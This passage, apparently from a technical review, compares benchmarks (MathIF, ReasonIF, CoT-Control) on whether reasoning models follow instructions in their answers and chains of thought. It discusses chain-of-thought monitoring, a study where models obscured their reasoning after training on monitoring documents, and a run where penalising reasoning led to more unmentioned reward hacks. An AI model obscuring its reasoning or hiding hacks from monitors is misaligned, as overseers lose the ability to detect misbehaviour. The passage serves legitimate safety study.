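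Training a model to reason can also affect whether its final response follows instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MathIF benchmark to measure this. Like the jar question, each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem with checkable instructions. The problems range from school exercises to the AIME. Each prompt has one to three instructions, drawn from 15 types that cover length, language and keywords, format, and fixed openings or endings.

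The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in only 50.71% of the prompts. These are 2025 models, so the scores are of historical interest, but the comparisons between training methods remain useful. The table shows how different kinds of training affected Qwen2.5-7B. The training runs used about 40,000 mathematics problems or a filtered subset of them, and none rewarded the model for following instructions.

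| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All instructions followed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Supervised, on long reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| The same, with a format reward of 0.1 | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Three other Qwen2.5 models also complied less after training without the format reward, but the drop was at most nine prompts out of 420, which could be chance. The format reward restored most of the compliance the 7-billion-parameter model had lost, but lowered its accuracy somewhat. It barely helped the two models already specialised in mathematics.

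Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but some of their evidence is weak. In four models, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant, which they interpret as a sign that models sacrifice one aim for the other. But the same pattern appears when correctness and compliance are unrelated, if a model achieves each less than half the time. One of the four models was correct 36.43% of the time and compliant 22.14% of the time. If the two were unrelated, 8% of its responses would be both, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant.

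They also found that adding instructions to the problems lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. Part of this drop may come from the verifier rejecting correct answers. MathIF requires an exact match with the reference answer, and its instructions change the language and layout of responses, which are among the most common reasons for a mathematics verifier to reject a correct answer. For the four models they broke down by dataset, the relative loss was larger on easy school problems than on the AIME. A loss of reasoning ability should do the most harm on the hardest problems, so false rejections could more easily produce this pattern.

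### Shorter reasoning and repeated instructions

Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought separates the instruction from the answer, so the model attends less to the instruction. Harder problems also tend to have longer reasoning, so they tested the effect of length directly. When they forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue reasoning each time it would have stopped, it followed fewer instructions. They then trained the same model further by reinforcement learning with different limits on response length, and gave no reward to responses that the limit cut off.

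| Limit in training | All instructions followed | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The tightest limit gave the highest compliance and the worst performance on mathematics. The trend in compliance is less steady than Fu and colleagues say, since compliance rises slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The difference between the highest and lowest compliance is 20 prompts.

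Their other remedy was to repeat the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.81% to 59.29% but lowered its correctness from 70.00% to 63.81%. They call the loss of correctness modest, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%, while the share of individual instructions it followed rose by less than a percentage point.

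These results show that a correctness reward doesn't teach compliance and may erode it. They don't show that correctness and compliance must conflict, since PARIF's second stage improved both, and VerIH training did less harm to legitimate requests when the models reasoned.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with six types of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals, or use no commas. It ran each question twice, applying the instruction once to the reasoning and once to the main response.

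Six open models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time on average when it applied to the response and 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning. The best, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 78.7% and 25.0%. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model followed instructions to reason in JSON or all capitals. The word limit was set for each model and dataset so that a model ignoring it would still meet it about 20% of the time, so some of the 15.6% may be accidental.

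Reasoning is usually longer than the answer, so it has more chances to break a rule. That may help explain why compliance was lower on harder problems, but it can't explain scores of zero.

Kwon and colleagues then finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its score from 0.11 to 0.27. Because this was supervised training, it does not show what a compliance reward on the reasoning would achieve. Under GRPO, such a reward could not teach a model to reason in capitals if none of its sampled reasoning was in capitals.

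### Two views of compliance in the reasoning

Kwon and colleagues want models to follow such instructions so that users can control how a model works as well as what it says. Users could read the reasoning in their own language, for example, or set a word limit to keep costs down. They also argue that programs could more easily audit structured reasoning, such as steps in JSON with evidence cited, and that models held to explicit rules would be less prone to reward hacking and harder to manipulate.

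The practical benefits are clear, but none of the paper's four research questions tests the claims about auditing and safety. Yu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the auditing claims. A program can confirm that every step is valid JSON, but this check doesn't show whether the steps had anything to do with the answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) takes the opposite view out of concern for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. That advantage depends on the reasoning being candid, and a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also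 be able to do so when it knows it is being monitored.

OpenAI can't easily test for that directly, so it measures whether models follow ordinary instructions about their reasoning. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks in its CoT-Control benchmark pairs a problem from an existing science, general-knowledge, tool-use or coding benchmark with one instruction, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. Thirteen models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. They were much better at controlling their final outputs.

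Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced this control. During mathematics training, the compliance of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten. MathIF shows a similar but smaller decline in final responses. In both cases, training rewarded correct answers but not compliance.

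OpenAI considers a low CoT-Control score encouraging, but it doesn't treat the score as a guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay informative. Following a rule to write in lowercase is only a proxy for the ability to hide something, and reasoning could become less informative for other reasons, including rewards applied directly to it. OpenAI says it avoids such rewards for its frontier reasoning models. It began reporting CoT-Control scores in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

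### Which kinds of control matter in newer models

Some recent models have more control over their reasoning text. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested models on eight instructions taken from ReasonIF and CoT-Control. The open model GLM-5.2 complied 50.0% of the time, while in similar tests Qwen3-32B scored 7.8% and OLMo 3.1 32B scored 2.9%. GLM-5.2's figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's range, because more than 90% of the questions came from two fairly easy benchmarks and the scoring allowed partial credit. Cheng also reported in an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody had noticed this at its release because CoT-Control did not yet exist.

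Van Deventer and colleagues then asked whether more control is associated with less informative reasoning. They compared 12 models on the same eight instructions and on six tests of monitorability. In these tests, a separate model reads the reasoning and tries to infer something about the response, such as which physics theorems the solution used.

The results depended on the kind of instruction. Models that were better at adding text to their reasoning also tended to be better at changing its style, with an average rank correlation of 0.61 among the six instructions of these kinds. Performance on the two instructions to leave something out was also correlated, at 0.74, but the average correlation between the two sets of instructions was −0.29. On the physics test, models that were better at adding text or changing style tended to have more informative reasoning, with correlations from 0.29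 to 0.74, while models that were better at leaving things out tended to have less informative reasoning, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37.

This partly reconciles the two views, since instructions about language or numbered steps seem to differ from instructions to omit things. But the evidence is thin. With 12 models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither negative correlation reaches that. Other monitorability tests showed weak or mixed relationships, and one showed positive correlations for all eight instructions.

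Van Deventer and colleagues also cite a study more directly relevant to OpenAI's concern. It found that, after training on documents about monitoring, models with more control over their reasoning were more likely to obscure it. Control over several properties of the reasoning predicted this, but control over letter case did not. A rule that the reasoning be in lowercase may therefore be among the less worrying ones to reward, but it also does little for the user.

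### Penalties that reached the reasoning by accident

A designer who chooses an answer-only reward still has to keep the reasoning from reaching the scorer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the error itself but did not notice it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of training.

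Google has measured the effects of such a mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes.

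During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to the model's vocabulary, not to the number of hacks it discussed openly, which fell much less by a rough calculation. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80, or by about 10%. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the model's writing far more than its behavior.

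In a similar run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in such talk, although the conclusion rests on one small run and one comparison. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
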